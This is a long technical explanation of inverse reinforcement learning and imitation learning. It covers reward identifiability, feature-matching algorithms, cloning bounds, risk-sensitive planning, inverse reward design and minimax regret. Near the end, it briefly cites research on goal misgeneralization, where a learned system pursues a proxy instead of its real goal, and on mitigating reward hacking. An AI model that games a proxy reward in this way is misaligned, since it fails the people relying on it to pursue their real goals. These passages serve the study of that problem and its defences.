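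With 100 states and four actions, there are 400 equations in 200 unknowns, the values of V₁ and V₂ at each state. At most 199 of the equations can be independent, because adding a constant to the reward never affects behaviour. The learner can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when 199 of the equations are independent.

The test often succeeds. Two experts were enough in all 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions, and on a 10×10 grid where a move went to a random neighbouring square with probability 0.4 for one expert and 0.2 for the other. Both experts were simulated and followed the assumed model exactly. In practice, the learner has to estimate the policies and transitions, and small errors can become large ones when the equations are nearly dependent.

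Some preferences stay hidden however many environments the learner sees. Rolland and colleagues proved that the reward is never identifiable if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of the demonstrator's actions and of everything else. She may love sunshine, but because she can't change the weather, that preference never influences her actions.

Assumptions about the form of the reward can replace missing data. If the reward depends only on the state, the button reward is impossible, which leaves one explanation for the lobby. Rolland and colleagues noted that, for a causal-entropy demonstrator, this assumption identifies the reward from one expert under exactly the condition that would otherwise require two experts with different discount factors. Knowing the reward's features also helps. They simulated a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity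 varies independently of its decisions. Two experts gave only 552 of the 799 independent equations needed, but once the learner knew that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, it recovered the weights (1, 1 and −1) exactly.

### When is the ambiguity harmless?

Skalse and colleagues call ambiguity harmless for a purpose if all the rewards that the data can't separate lead to the same result. If the purpose is to act optimally in the environment where the demonstrations took place, the ambiguity left by a Boltzmann or causal-entropy policy is harmless, because shaping doesn't change the optimal policy there. The posterior mean reward also has the same optimal policy, since averaging shaped versions of a reward gives another shaped version, whose potential is the average of theirs. The previous section showed that if the demonstrator is optimal and the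 learner knows her whole policy, that policy is also optimal for the posterior mean reward.

Demonstrations may not tell the learner what to do when its options differ from the demonstrator's. Suppose a place gives a reward of θ if it is red plus 1 − θ if it is warm, and the learner's prior for θ is uniform on [0, 1]. The demonstrator repeatedly chooses between a place that is both red and warm and a place that is neither, and always picks the first. The first gives a reward of θ + (1 − θ) = 1 and the second gives 0, whatever θ is, so her choices are equally probable under every θ and the learner's posterior stays uniform. This is harmless if the learner faces the same two places. But if it has to choose between a place that is only red and a place that is only warm, each has an expected reward of 0.5, while a learner that knew θ would get the larger of θ and 1 − θ, which averages 0.75. The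 Bayesian regret is 0.25, and more demonstrations of the same kind will never reduce it.

Adding the red-only and warm-only places to the demonstrator's options would help the learner only if she made mistakes, because a perfect demonstrator would still always pick the place that is both red and warm. With β = 2 and θ = 0.9, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would choose the red-only place by mistake about five times as often as the warm-only place, and the learner could estimate θ from that ratio.

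New transitions cause the same problem. In the rewired lobby, a learner that thinks the button and garden rewards equally likely expects 0.5 from either button, while one that knew the reward would earn 1. This is consistent with the result of Ng and colleagues that shaping is safe in every MDP, even though the two rewards differ only by shaping in the original lobby. Their bonus depends on the state the learner reaches. The garden reward differs from the button reward by a bonus of −1 for pressing right, which was calculated for a press that leads to the garden. After the rewiring, the press leads to the garage, where the potential is 0, so −1 is no longer the correct shaping bonus.

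Rewards that depend on where an action leads are even more ambiguous. Suppose a shortcut leads to a beach or a swamp with equal probability, and the alternative is a safe road worth 0. The demonstrator's choice depends only on the shortcut's average reward, which is 1 whether the beach is worth 10 and the swamp −8 or the reverse, so the demonstrations are the same in both cases. But if the shortcut leads the learner to the beach 90% of the time, the average is 8.2 in the first case and −6.2 in the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for any state and action whose transitions have changed, a reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly can have any average. That result needs the reward to depend on the next state, but the lobby example shows that shaping causes trouble even when it doesn't.

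Rolland and colleagues show that a learner can safely move to a new environment exactly when watching another expert there would tell it nothing more about the reward. They tested this condition on a grid where wind pushes the agent one extra square, so the state includes a wind direction that nobody controls. The reward was not identifiable, but after the learner had watched four experts who faced different winds, a fifth added no information, and the learner's policy under a new wind pattern was optimal. The investment model also met the condition, even for a third environment where productivity was far more volatile than in the two the learner had seen.

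### How the prior sets the scale

As the kitchen example showed, the posterior mean also depends on the size of each candidate reward, which a perfect demonstrator never reveals. Suppose the learner must choose between A and B. With probability 0.8 the true reward makes A better by 1, and with probability 0.2 it makes B better by 10. On average B is better by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the learner picks B. Dividing the second reward by 10 doesn't change which policies are optimal for it, so a perfect demonstrator would behave the same way, but A is now better on average by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The learner picks B only if B's advantage under the second reward is more than 4.

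The scale of the two possible rewards matters when they disagree about the best action, because the learner then has to trade one off against the other. This happens in new environments and in parts of the old one that the demonstrations didn't cover.

Every Bayesian method therefore sets the scale somehow. Ramachandran and Amir limit each reward to between −R_max and R_max. The office-supplies game makes the weights on paperclips and staples add up to 1, which assumes that someone who cares only about paperclips cares about them as much as someone who cares only about staples cares about staples. That may be sensible, but the learner can't check it by watching a perfect demonstrator. If the demonstrator is noisy and the learner knows β, it can infer the scale, but an error in β will make the inferred scale wrong. If the learner has to estimate β as well, only the prior can separate β from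 the size of the reward.

The posterior-mean theorem still holds in all these cases. If the learner has grounds to think that B would matter ten times as much, B is the right choice, but those grounds must come from somewhere other than the demonstrations. In the red-and-warm task, a learner whose prior density is 2θ has a posterior mean of 2/3 and picks the red place, while one whose prior density is 2(1 − θ) has a posterior mean of 1/3 and picks the warm place. Both are best responding to the same demonstrator after seeing the same demonstrations. If θ is 0.2, the learner that picks red earns 0.2 instead of 0.8, a regret of 0.6. It had calculated an expected regret of only 0.08, and that low estimate also came from its prior.

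## What can the learner guarantee without knowing the reward?

A learner that relies on its prior can make a large mistake without noticing, as with the red and warm places. It can often avoid this by aiming only to do about as well as the demonstrator. If it can reproduce every aspect of her behaviour that might affect the reward, it reaches that goal whatever the reward is.

### Feature expectations

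When the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, the value of a policy π is θ · μ(π), where μ(π) stands for its feature expectations:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \phi(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big].$$

Write μ_E for the demonstrator's feature expectations, and suppose that the learner finds a policy π̃ whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of hers. Abbeel and Ng scale the weights so that their absolute values sum to at most 1, which means that the length of θ is also at most 1. Then

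$$\big|V(\tilde\pi) - V(\pi_E)\big| = \big|\theta\cdot(\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu_E)\big| \le \|\theta\|_2\,\|\mu(\tilde\pi)-\mu_E\|_2 \le \varepsilon.$$

The middle step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the product of two vectors is never more than the product of their lengths.

For example, the driver who stays in the middle lane and never crashes has feature expectations (10, 0). A learner with (9.6, 0.3) is √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5 away. Under the earlier weights of 0.2 for the middle lane and −0.8 for a crash, the learner loses 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.32. Other weights would give a different loss, but never more than 0.5.

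The proof uses neither the true weights nor any assumption that the demonstrator is optimal, so the guarantee holds even if many rewards explain her behaviour equally well. But the features must cover everything she cares about. If the best weighted sum of features differs from her true reward by up to 0.01 per step and γ = 0.99, the estimated value of each policy can be wrong by up to 1, so the learner may lose up to 2 more than the bound.

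### Abbeel and Ng's algorithm

To match the demonstrator, the learner needs an estimate of μ_E, which it gets by averaging the discounted feature totals of m demonstrations. It also needs to know the transitions, so that it can plan. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm then builds up a collection of policies:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy in the collection by the widest margin t.
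3. If t ≤ ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for the reward w · φ(s), add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, because w defines a reward that would explain why the expert doesn't behave like any of the policies found so far. When the algorithm stops, for any weights, at least one policy in the collection does no more than ε worse than she does. A person can try out the policies and choose one, or the learner can mix them by picking one at random at the start of each run and following it to the end. The mixture's feature expectations are the average of its policies' feature expectations, weighted by the probability of picking each policy. The margin t is the distance from μ_E to the feature expectations of the nearest mixture.

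Suppose a simulator offers only three driving policies, scored on speed and safety. Their feature expectations are (10, 4) for the fast policy, (2, 10) for the careful one and (2, 2) for the poor one. The expert's are (4, 5). A learner that starts with the poor policy differs from the expert by (2, 3), a distance of 3.6. If those differences are used as reward weights, the careful policy is best. The mixture of the poor and careful policies closest to the expert has feature expectations (2, 5), which is 2 away and differs only in speed. The fast policy is best for speed. With all three policies, the learner can match the expert's feature expectations by using the fast policy 25% of the time, the careful one 31% and the poor one 44%.

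Abbeel and Ng proved that the algorithm stops after at most

$$n = O\!\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\right)$$

iterations, and that the learner comes within ε of the demonstrator with probability at least 1 − δ if it sees

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations. With 64 features, δ = 0.05 and ε equal to a tenth of the largest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), that is about 100,000 demonstrations. The proof's limit on iterations comes to about 56,000.

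In practice far fewer demonstrations were enough. The experiment used a 128×128 gridworld with 64 square regions, a few of which carried a reward. Moves failed 30% of the time. The algorithm came close to the expert's performance after a handful of demonstrations, while a learner that copied the expert's action in states it had seen and acted at random elsewhere needed many more. The comparison somewhat favours the algorithm because it was given the transitions and the regions. The reported score is also for the best policy in its collection, which a learner could not identify without the reward.

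In the driving simulator experiments, one of the researchers demonstrated five styles for two minutes each, including one that hit as many cars as possible. After 30 iterations, the researchers picked a policy for each style by inspection, and every policy drove in the demonstrated style. Some of the inferred reward weights were odd. In one style, the demonstrator stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars, hitting every car in that lane. The inferred weight on collisions was slightly positive (0.009), although the demonstrator was meant to ignore the cars, not to hit them. The learned policy still collided about as often as the demonstrator did (0.054 against 0.060).

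### Playing against the worst reward

A learner that matches the demonstrator performs no better and no worse than she does, so if she drives badly, the learner will too. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, removed the upper limit by assuming the learner knows whether each feature is good or bad. They define every feature so that more of it is never worse, which makes all the weights zero or positive, and scale the weights to sum to 1.

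They then treat the problem as a zero-sum game. The learner chooses a mixture of policies ψ, and an opponent chooses the weights that make the learner look worst compared with the demonstrator. The value of the game is

$$v^* = \max_{\psi}\,\min_{w}\,\big[w\cdot\mu(\psi) - w\cdot\mu_E\big].$$

This value is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it would be the same if the opponent chose the weights first. The learner could then play the optimal policy for those weights, which is at least as good as the demonstrator's.

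The value is positive exactly when some mixture of policies collects more of every feature than the expert does. In the three-policy example, driving fast half the time and carefully the other half gives (6, 7), which exceeds the expert's (4, 5) by 2 on both features. The learner therefore gains 2 over the expert whatever the weights are, while exact matching gains nothing.

There are far too many policies to solve the game directly, so Syed and Schapire use a multiplicative-weights algorithm, which they call MWAL:

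1. Give every feature the same weight.
2. Compute the best policy for the current weights.
3. Compare its feature expectations with the demonstrator's. Shrink the weight of each feature by a factor that is smaller the further the policy is ahead on it, then rescale the weights to sum to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are T policies, then return the mixture that picks each with probability 1/T.

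Features on which the learner lags gain weight relative to the rest, so later policies make up the difference. The mixture ψ satisfies V(ψ) ≥ V(π_E) + v* − ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

$$T \ge \frac{9\ln k}{2(\varepsilon'(1-\gamma))^2} \quad\text{and}\quad m \ge \frac{2}{(\varepsilon'(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

Here ε′ is ε/3 if planning is exact and the demonstrations are long, and smaller otherwise. In the setting used above, with 64 features, these bounds come to about 17,000 iterations and 14,000 demonstrations. The gap between the two algorithms' iteration bounds widens with more features. With 1,000 features, MWAL needs at most 28,000 iterations, while the bound for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm exceeds a million. The reduction in demonstrations comes from the analysis, and Syed and Schapire believe it applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm too.

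They compared the two in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road:

| | Speed | Collisions per second | Times off the road per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert, indifferent to collisions | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Abbeel and Ng's algorithm | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert, who tries to crash | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Abbeel and Ng's algorithm | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
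| MWAL | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL with no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The last row comes from setting μ_E to zero, so that the learner maximises its own reward under the worst weights. The learner got the same three results with a bad expert as with no expert. It drove well because it knew that collisions are bad, which it could not have learned from the bad expert.

If the learner isn't sure whether a feature is good or bad, it can include both the feature and its negative. But any gain on one is then a loss on the other, so v*, the improvement over the expert that the learner can guarantee, is zero, and the learner goes back to imitating the expert.

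The choice of features can have the same effect by accident. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, tested MWAL on random problems and found that it tracked the demonstrator closely but never beat her. They suggested that worst-case methods are too conservative, but their features give a more specific reason. They used visits to each state as the features, and the discounted visits always add up to 1/(1 − γ), so a policy can visit one state more only by visiting another less. No mixture can therefore beat the demonstrator on every feature, and v* is zero in every such problem.

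### How many demonstrations does copying need?

The learner could also skip rewards and planning. Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's action in each state, then takes that action. It needs no list of features or knowledge of the transitions. But a small mistake can take the learner to a state the demonstrator never visited, where it has nothing to copy and makes more mistakes.

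Suppose a task has H steps, each with a reward of 1, and the learner errs with probability 0.001 at each step and earns nothing from its first error onward. It loses 4.9 on average over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200. Doubling the length about doubles both the chance of an error and the average reward lost to one, so the loss grows roughly as H².

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, showed that this weakness is not limited to cloning. With S states and m demonstrations, cloning a deterministic expert loses at most about SH²/m, and in the worst case no method can do better by more than a constant factor. This holds even if the learner can act in the environment and ask the expert what she would do in each state it reaches. A learner that knows the transitions can reduce the loss to at most about SH^{3/2}/m by copying the expert in the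 states it has seen and using the transitions to fit its behaviour elsewhere to the data. With 100 states, 100 steps and 100,000 demonstrations, these bounds are 10 and 1 out of a possible 100, ignoring constants.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found a much better rate for an expert who follows the same rule at every step. Let Π be the set of policies the learner considers, which must include the expert's, and let R be the largest total reward of a run. If the learner minimises the logarithmic loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to her action), then its loss in value is at most of order

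$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{m}.$$

The horizon H appears only through R. When each step earns a reward of up to 1, R = H, so the loss grows in proportion to H instead of H².

When every policy in Π is deterministic, a short counting argument gives this rate. Let p be the probability that a candidate policy disagrees with the expert somewhere along one of her runs. The candidate agrees with all m demonstrations with probability (1 − p)^m, which is less than δ/|Π| if p is above log(|Π|/δ)/m. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that agrees with all the demonstrations has p at most log(|Π|/δ)/m. Such a policy does exactly what the expert does until their first disagreement, which happens in a fraction p of runs and lowers the return by at most R. The older analysis estimated the error per step and multiplied it by the horizon twice.

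The 2020 and 2024 results are consistent because Rajaraman and colleagues let the expert use a different rule at every step. With 100 states and four actions, there are 4^100 deterministic rules, so log|Π| is about 139. For 100 steps and 100,000 demonstrations, Foster and colleagues' rate is 100 × 139 / 100,000 ≈ 0.14. If the rule can change at each step, log|Π| is 100 times larger and the rate becomes 14, close to the 10 above. An expert who uses the same rule at every step is therefore easier to imitate.

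A noisy expert is harder to copy. Foster and colleagues proved that for a stationary expert who randomises, as a Boltzmann-rational one does, quadratic growth in H is unavoidable in the worst case, although the growth is linear if bad actions are easy enough to recover from. They also cloned simulated experts on a walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider. With total reward scaled to the same range, longer episodes did not worsen the clone's performance on the walking robot and slightly improved it in BeamRider.

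The bound for cloning depends on the size of the policy class, while the bound for feature matching depends on the number of features. In Abbeel and Ng's gridworld, a learner that allowed any action in any of the 16,384 states would have log|Π| ≈ 22,700, while feature matching had to estimate only 64 numbers. But cloning a deterministic expert improves faster with more data, since its bound halves when the number of demonstrations doubles, while the bound for feature matching halves only when the number quadruples.

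### A known set of rewards and several answers

*The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) studies a learner that knows more about the reward and may give more than one response. Each task is a single step in which the demonstrator, who may be arbitrarily bad, sees a context, such as a question, and gives one response. The learner sees m of these context-response pairs but never sees a reward. It knows that the true reward is one of N functions with values between 0 and 1. At test time it returns k responses and earns the reward of the best one, which Chakraborty and Ma compare with the demonstrator's average reward for a single response.

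They proved that for any k of at least 2, a learner exists whose shortfall against her is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

$$\frac{3\log N}{m\log k} + \frac{3\log(1/\delta)+1}{m}.$$

To guarantee a shortfall of at most ε, the number of demonstrations needed in the worst case is of the following order:

| | One response | k ≥ 2 responses |
|---|---|---|
| For one true reward, fixed in advance | (log N + log(1/δ)) / ε² | (log N / log k + log(1/δ)) / ε |
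| For all N rewards at once | (log N + log(1/δ)) / ε² | (log N + log(1/δ)) / ε |

The entry at the bottom right is tight when ε is well below 1/k. With N = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the theorem requires 3,989 demonstrations for two responses and 1,996 for eight. For one response, the formula gives about 99,000, ignoring constant factors.

Chakraborty and Ma explain the gap with a question that has two answers, only one of which is right. The demonstrator gives the right answer with probability 1/2 + 2ε, or 52% if ε = 0.01. A learner limited to one answer needs on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations to detect which one she favours, because her bias is so slight. A learner allowed two answers can give both and always be right, without any data. If the demonstrator is optimal, there is no such bias to detect, and a learner limited to one answer also needs only on the order of 1/ε demonstrations.

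The algorithm gives every candidate reward a weight, split across a series of thresholds that the reward might reach. It picks the response that reaches thresholds with the most total weight, then the response that reaches the most of the remaining weight, and so on. It then multiplies a threshold's weight by 1 + k/4 if only the demonstrator's response reached it, or by 3/4 if only the learner's responses did. No weight falls to zero, so a bad demonstration can't eliminate the true reward.

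An apprentice that works alone can rarely use this result, because someone has to recognise the best of the k responses. A robot that makes one batch of office supplies, for example, can't offer two and let the demonstrator choose. The algorithm also has to search all responses for the one that covers the most weight, which may take a lot of computation, and the theorem doesn't apply to infinite sets of rewards or to tasks with several steps.

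### Does the best response match the demonstrator's features?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues claimed a direct link between feature matching and the posterior-mean theorem. They noted that policies with the same feature expectations have the same value, and concluded that the learner's best response to an expert demonstrator is to match the feature counts observed in the learning phase.

Their own office-supplies example contradicts this. The features are the numbers of paperclips and staples. After the demonstrator makes (2, 0), the learner can make (90, 0), (50, 50) or (0, 90), so it can't match her. It also shouldn't try to get close. The nearest batch to (2, 0) is (50, 50), at a distance of 69, while (90, 0) is 88 away. But at the posterior mean of θ = 3/4, (50, 50) earns 50, while the best response, (90, 0), earns 67.5. If the learner may mix batches, Abbeel and Ng's final step picks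 the nearest mixture, (46, 44), by making only paperclips 51% of the time and only staples 49% of the time. This earns 45.5 on average, which is even less than (50, 50) earns.

The claim does hold under stronger conditions. Suppose the learner faces the same task as the demonstrator, with the same abilities and the same distribution of starting states, and her behaviour is optimal under every θ that the learner still thinks possible. Then for any policy π,

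$$\mathbb{E}[\theta]\cdot\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[\theta\cdot\mu(\pi)] \le \mathbb{E}[\theta\cdot\mu_E] = \mathbb{E}[\theta]\cdot\mu_E.$$

No policy does better than the demonstrator's under the average reward, so any policy that matches her features is a best response. A policy with quite different features can be just as good. If the learner, like the demonstrator, could make only two items, it would respond to (2, 0) with (2, 0).

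The claim fails for a noisy demonstrator even when the task is the same, because a learner that matches her features reproduces mistakes it could avoid after watching her long enough.

The navigation experiment of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues doesn't meet the conditions either. The demonstration starts in the middle of a map, but the robot starts its own task in a random place, where collecting the demonstrator's feature totals may be impossible or unwise. The robot instead used maximum-entropy IRL, which fits the reward weights by matching features, and then maximised the inferred reward. Matching features in the demonstrator's task can be a good way to estimate the reward even when matching them in the learner's task is a bad way to act.

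### Guarding against every reward or trusting a prior

The guarantees of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and Schapire hold for each reward separately. The posterior-mean policy is best only on average over the learner's beliefs, so it can do badly under a reward that was unlikely under the prior. In the red-and-warm task, the learner that picked red expected 2/3 but earned only 0.2 when θ was 0.2. The version of MWAL without an expert would toss a coin between the two places and earn 0.5 on average for every θ. If the learner's prior is right, the coin toss earns 1/6 less in expectation than picking red.

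Worst-case methods can also ignore useful information in the demonstrations. Suppose the learner in the office-supplies game sees (2, 0) and then plays Syed and Schapire's game. Its best strategy is to make 50 of each item about 98% of the time and 90 paperclips the rest of the time, which beats the demonstrator's reward by at least 48.9 for every θ. The demonstrator's choice shows that she doesn't prefer staples, but Syed and Schapire's game uses her feature totals only as a score to beat, and still lets the opponent choose a reward that counts only staples. A Bayesian learner with a uniform prior uses the evidence from her choice, makes 90 paperclips, and expects a reward of 67.5 instead of about 50.

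Experiments show a similar advantage for using the evidence when the model is right. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested their Bayesian method on demonstrations from simulated Boltzmann-rational demonstrators. Averaged over 100 random problems, its policy outperformed the demonstrator's even when the demonstrator was nearly optimal, while MWAL only matched the demonstrator. A version of Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method did worse than both methods, which Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis attributed to its restrictive prior. The conditions favoured their own method, because the simulated rewards came from the same family of distributions as its prior and the demonstrators followed the rule of behaviour that it assumed.

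## What if a disaster matters more than a good average?

Suppose the learner comes to a marsh that never appears in the demonstrations. Under its posterior, crossing the marsh is equally likely to be worth +11 or −10, and the path around it is certainly worth 0. Crossing is worth 0.5 on average, so the posterior-mean policy crosses, and half the time it loses 10. It would also cross if the two values were +1,001 and −1,000, because only the average affects its choice.

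Bajgar and colleagues built a small grid where the policy with the best average risks a disaster. The learner knows the reward of every square except one, whose reward has a prior mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. The single demonstration is consistent with both crossing that square and going around it. The posterior-mean policy crosses it, because crossing has an expected value of 8.0, compared with 5.2 for going around. When the learner plans with the mean minus two standard deviations, the value of crossing falls to 2.7 and the learner goes around.

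### Measuring the bad cases

Finance has two standard measures of how badly a gamble can go. Let X be the value of a policy, which is uncertain because the reward is. For a level α such as 0.95, the value at risk (VaR) is the largest number that X reaches or exceeds with probability at least α:

$$\text{VaR}_\alpha[X] = \sup\{x : P(X \ge x) \ge \alpha\}.$$

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of X over the worst 1 − α of cases. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use a formula for it that also works when X has only a few possible values:

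$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \max_{\sigma}\Big(\sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,\sigma - X)\big]\Big).$$

At α = 0.95, crossing the marsh has a VaR and a CVaR of −10, because the worst 5% of cases all fall in the bad half. Both are 0 for the path, so a learner that maximises either one takes the path. At α = 0, CVaR is the ordinary average, and a learner that maximises it crosses the marsh. Once α rises above 0.045, that learner takes the path instead, so even slight caution by this measure changes its choice.

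VaR and CVaR differ when the disaster is rare. Suppose crossing is worth 11 with probability 0.96 and −100 with probability 0.04. The VaR at α = 0.95 is 11, and it would still be 11 if the bad outcome were −1,000,000. The CVaR is (0.04 × −100 + 0.01 × 11) / 0.05 ≈ −78. VaR is also much harder to optimise than CVaR. Finding the policy with the best VaR under uncertain rewards is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time.

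### Trading the average against the tail

Brown and colleagues' method, BROIL, maximises a weighted sum of the average and the CVaR:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^\pi(R)\big] + (1-\lambda)\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha\big[V^\pi(R)\big].$$

Setting λ = 1 gives the posterior-mean policy, and λ = 0 gives the policy with the best CVaR. With α = 0.95, crossing the marsh scores 0.5λ − 10(1 − λ), so the learner crosses only if λ is above 0.952.

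The problem is a linear programme because value is linear in visit counts. Take N sampled rewards R₁, …, R_N with probabilities pᵢ, and let u(s, a) be the discounted visit count for action a in state s. Giving each sample a variable zᵢ for its shortfall below σ, the programme is

$$\max_{u,\,\sigma,\,z}\ \lambda\sum_i p_i\,(u\cdot R_i) + (1-\lambda)\Big(\sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_i p_i z_i\Big)$$

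subject to

$$z_i \ge \sigma - u\cdot R_i,\qquad z_i \ge 0,\qquad u \ge 0,$$

$$\sum_a u(s',a) = p_0(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a}T(s'\mid s,a)\,u(s,a)\quad\text{for every state } s'.$$

The last line ensures that some policy can produce the visit counts by requiring visits to a state to equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted visits that lead into it. The learner recovers its policy by dividing each u(s, a) by the total for state s. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous states and unknown transitions.

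They tested it on a factory that must decide when to replace machine parts. Doing nothing costs little on average, but its cost has a long tail that grows as the machine ages. With λ = 1, the policy never replaced anything. With λ = 0 and α = 0.99, it sometimes replaced parts in the two middle stages of ageing and always did in the last. Intermediate settings gave up a little average return for a much better CVaR. These policies randomise because mixing two actions spreads the risk when each is bad under different rewards. Similarly, a coin toss between the red and warm places earned 0.5 for every θ.

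In a second test, two kinds of caution led to different policies. The demonstration kept to white squares and avoided red ones, but it didn't show how bad red was. The posterior-mean policy took a shortcut through red. A learner that maximised the CVaR of its own return still crossed one red square, because white squares might be bad too and the detour was long. A learner that maximised the CVaR of the difference between its return and the demonstrator's avoided red completely. Both learners had better averages and better tails than maximum-entropy IRL and a worst-case method by Syed and colleagues. The comparison used the same posterior that BROIL optimises, so it shows that the optimisation works but is weak evidence of performance under a true reward.

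Another way to approximate CVaR is to sample N reward models and improve the policy on the k worst. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) describes this method. The learner ignores risk when k = N and is very cautious when k is small and N is large.

### Terrain the designer forgot

People who write a reward function by hand can also leave things out. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, much as an apprentice treats a demonstration. If the designer writes weights w′ and her true weights are w, they assume that

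$$P(w' \mid w) \propto e^{\beta\, w\cdot\bar\phi(w')},$$

where φ̄(w′) is the average feature totals that a robot pursuing w′ collects in the environment she had in mind. She is therefore likely to write a reward that leads to good behaviour there. One of their approximations is to work out how a robot would behave under w′ in that environment, treat the result as β demonstrations, and run maximum-entropy IRL on them.

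In their test, the designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Her training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, but 5% of the test map is lava. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the robot can't infer from the written reward whether she wants it to avoid lava. A robot that took the reward literally could drive through it. The cautious robot sampled weights from its posterior, planned for the worst of them, and reliably avoided the lava when it had a feature for each kind of terrain.

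In a harder version, the robot observed only 50 noisy numbers per square and had no lava feature. It still largely avoided lava when the designer had fitted her reward to the raw numbers. It did worse when her reward depended on a classifier that was trained without lava and could misclassify it as the target, though the literal robot also did worse in that case.

Planning for the worst case, unlike planning for the average, can change its choice when every option's value under a given reward shifts by the same amount. Suppose we subtract the value of crossing the marsh from both options under each reward, so that crossing is worth 0 and the path is worth −11 or +10. Each reward still ranks the options as before, and the average still favours crossing, but now the worst case favours crossing too. A cautious learner therefore needs a reference point that counts as safe. Hadfield-Menell and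 colleagues tried three, and the best was the feature totals from the training environment. They think this was because the test map usually offered a route like those in training, and they expect the best reference point to vary from task to task.

### Minimax regret

Regret doesn't need a reference point, because it compares policies under the same reward. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, choose the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest:

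$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{R\in\mathcal{R}}\ \big[V^*(R) - V^\pi(R)\big].$$

Here 𝓡 is the feasible reward set, and the learner needs no prior over it. If the result is δ, no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than δ under any reward in 𝓡.

A learner that uses minimax regret may still risk disaster. In the marsh, always crossing has a maximum regret of 10, and always taking the path has a maximum regret of 11, since the learner might miss the +11. The best mixture crosses 52% of the time and limits the regret to 5.2 whichever reward is true. This mixture would be the same if the learner thought the marsh had only a 1% chance of being good, although crossing would then lose 9.8 on average. The criterion also needs limits on the size of the rewards, because the regret could otherwise be infinite, and those limits affect the decision much as a prior would.

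The usual worst-case rule, maximin, picks the policy with the highest value under its worst reward, so it takes the path around the marsh. Regan and Boutilier found that on random MDPs with ten states, minimax-regret policies came much closer to the true optimum than maximin policies as the system narrowed its bounds on the rewards. But minimax regret took far longer to compute, and they could compute it exactly only for small problems. A faster approximation had an average error well under 10%.

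*Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also applies minimax regret to sets of candidate rewards in IRL. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a related criterion when the uncertainty is about which situations will arise. A system can learn to pursue a proxy that usually coincides with its real goal in training. If pursuing the proxy is a mistake in 1% of training situations, with a loss of 1 each time, the average loss is only 0.01, which imperfect training may not correct. The 2025 paper proves that approximately maximising the average can leave a policy that pursues the proxy in place, while approximately minimising the largest expected regret rules it out.

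Maximin is also still used. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains policies against the worst reward consistent with a given proxy. In several environments, these policies performed better in the worst case than those trained with earlier methods.

### Putting a number on the possible loss

A person deciding whether to deploy a learned policy may want to know how much it could lose. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a way to estimate this for any policy:

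1. Sample rewards from the posterior, with weights whose absolute values sum to 1.
2. Compute the policy's regret under each sampled reward.
3. Sort the regrets and read off a high quantile, moving up a few places to allow for the limited number of samples.

With 1,000 independent samples, a 95% upper confidence bound on the 0.95 quantile of regret is the 961st smallest regret. Without the allowance for sampling error, the estimate would be about the 950th smallest.

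They tested the bound on 200 random 9×9 grids, using policies from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. The older guarantee comes from Syed and Schapire's analysis. The table gives the average amount by which each bound exceeded the true regret:

| Demonstrations | Brown and Niekum's bound | Older guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 47.53 |

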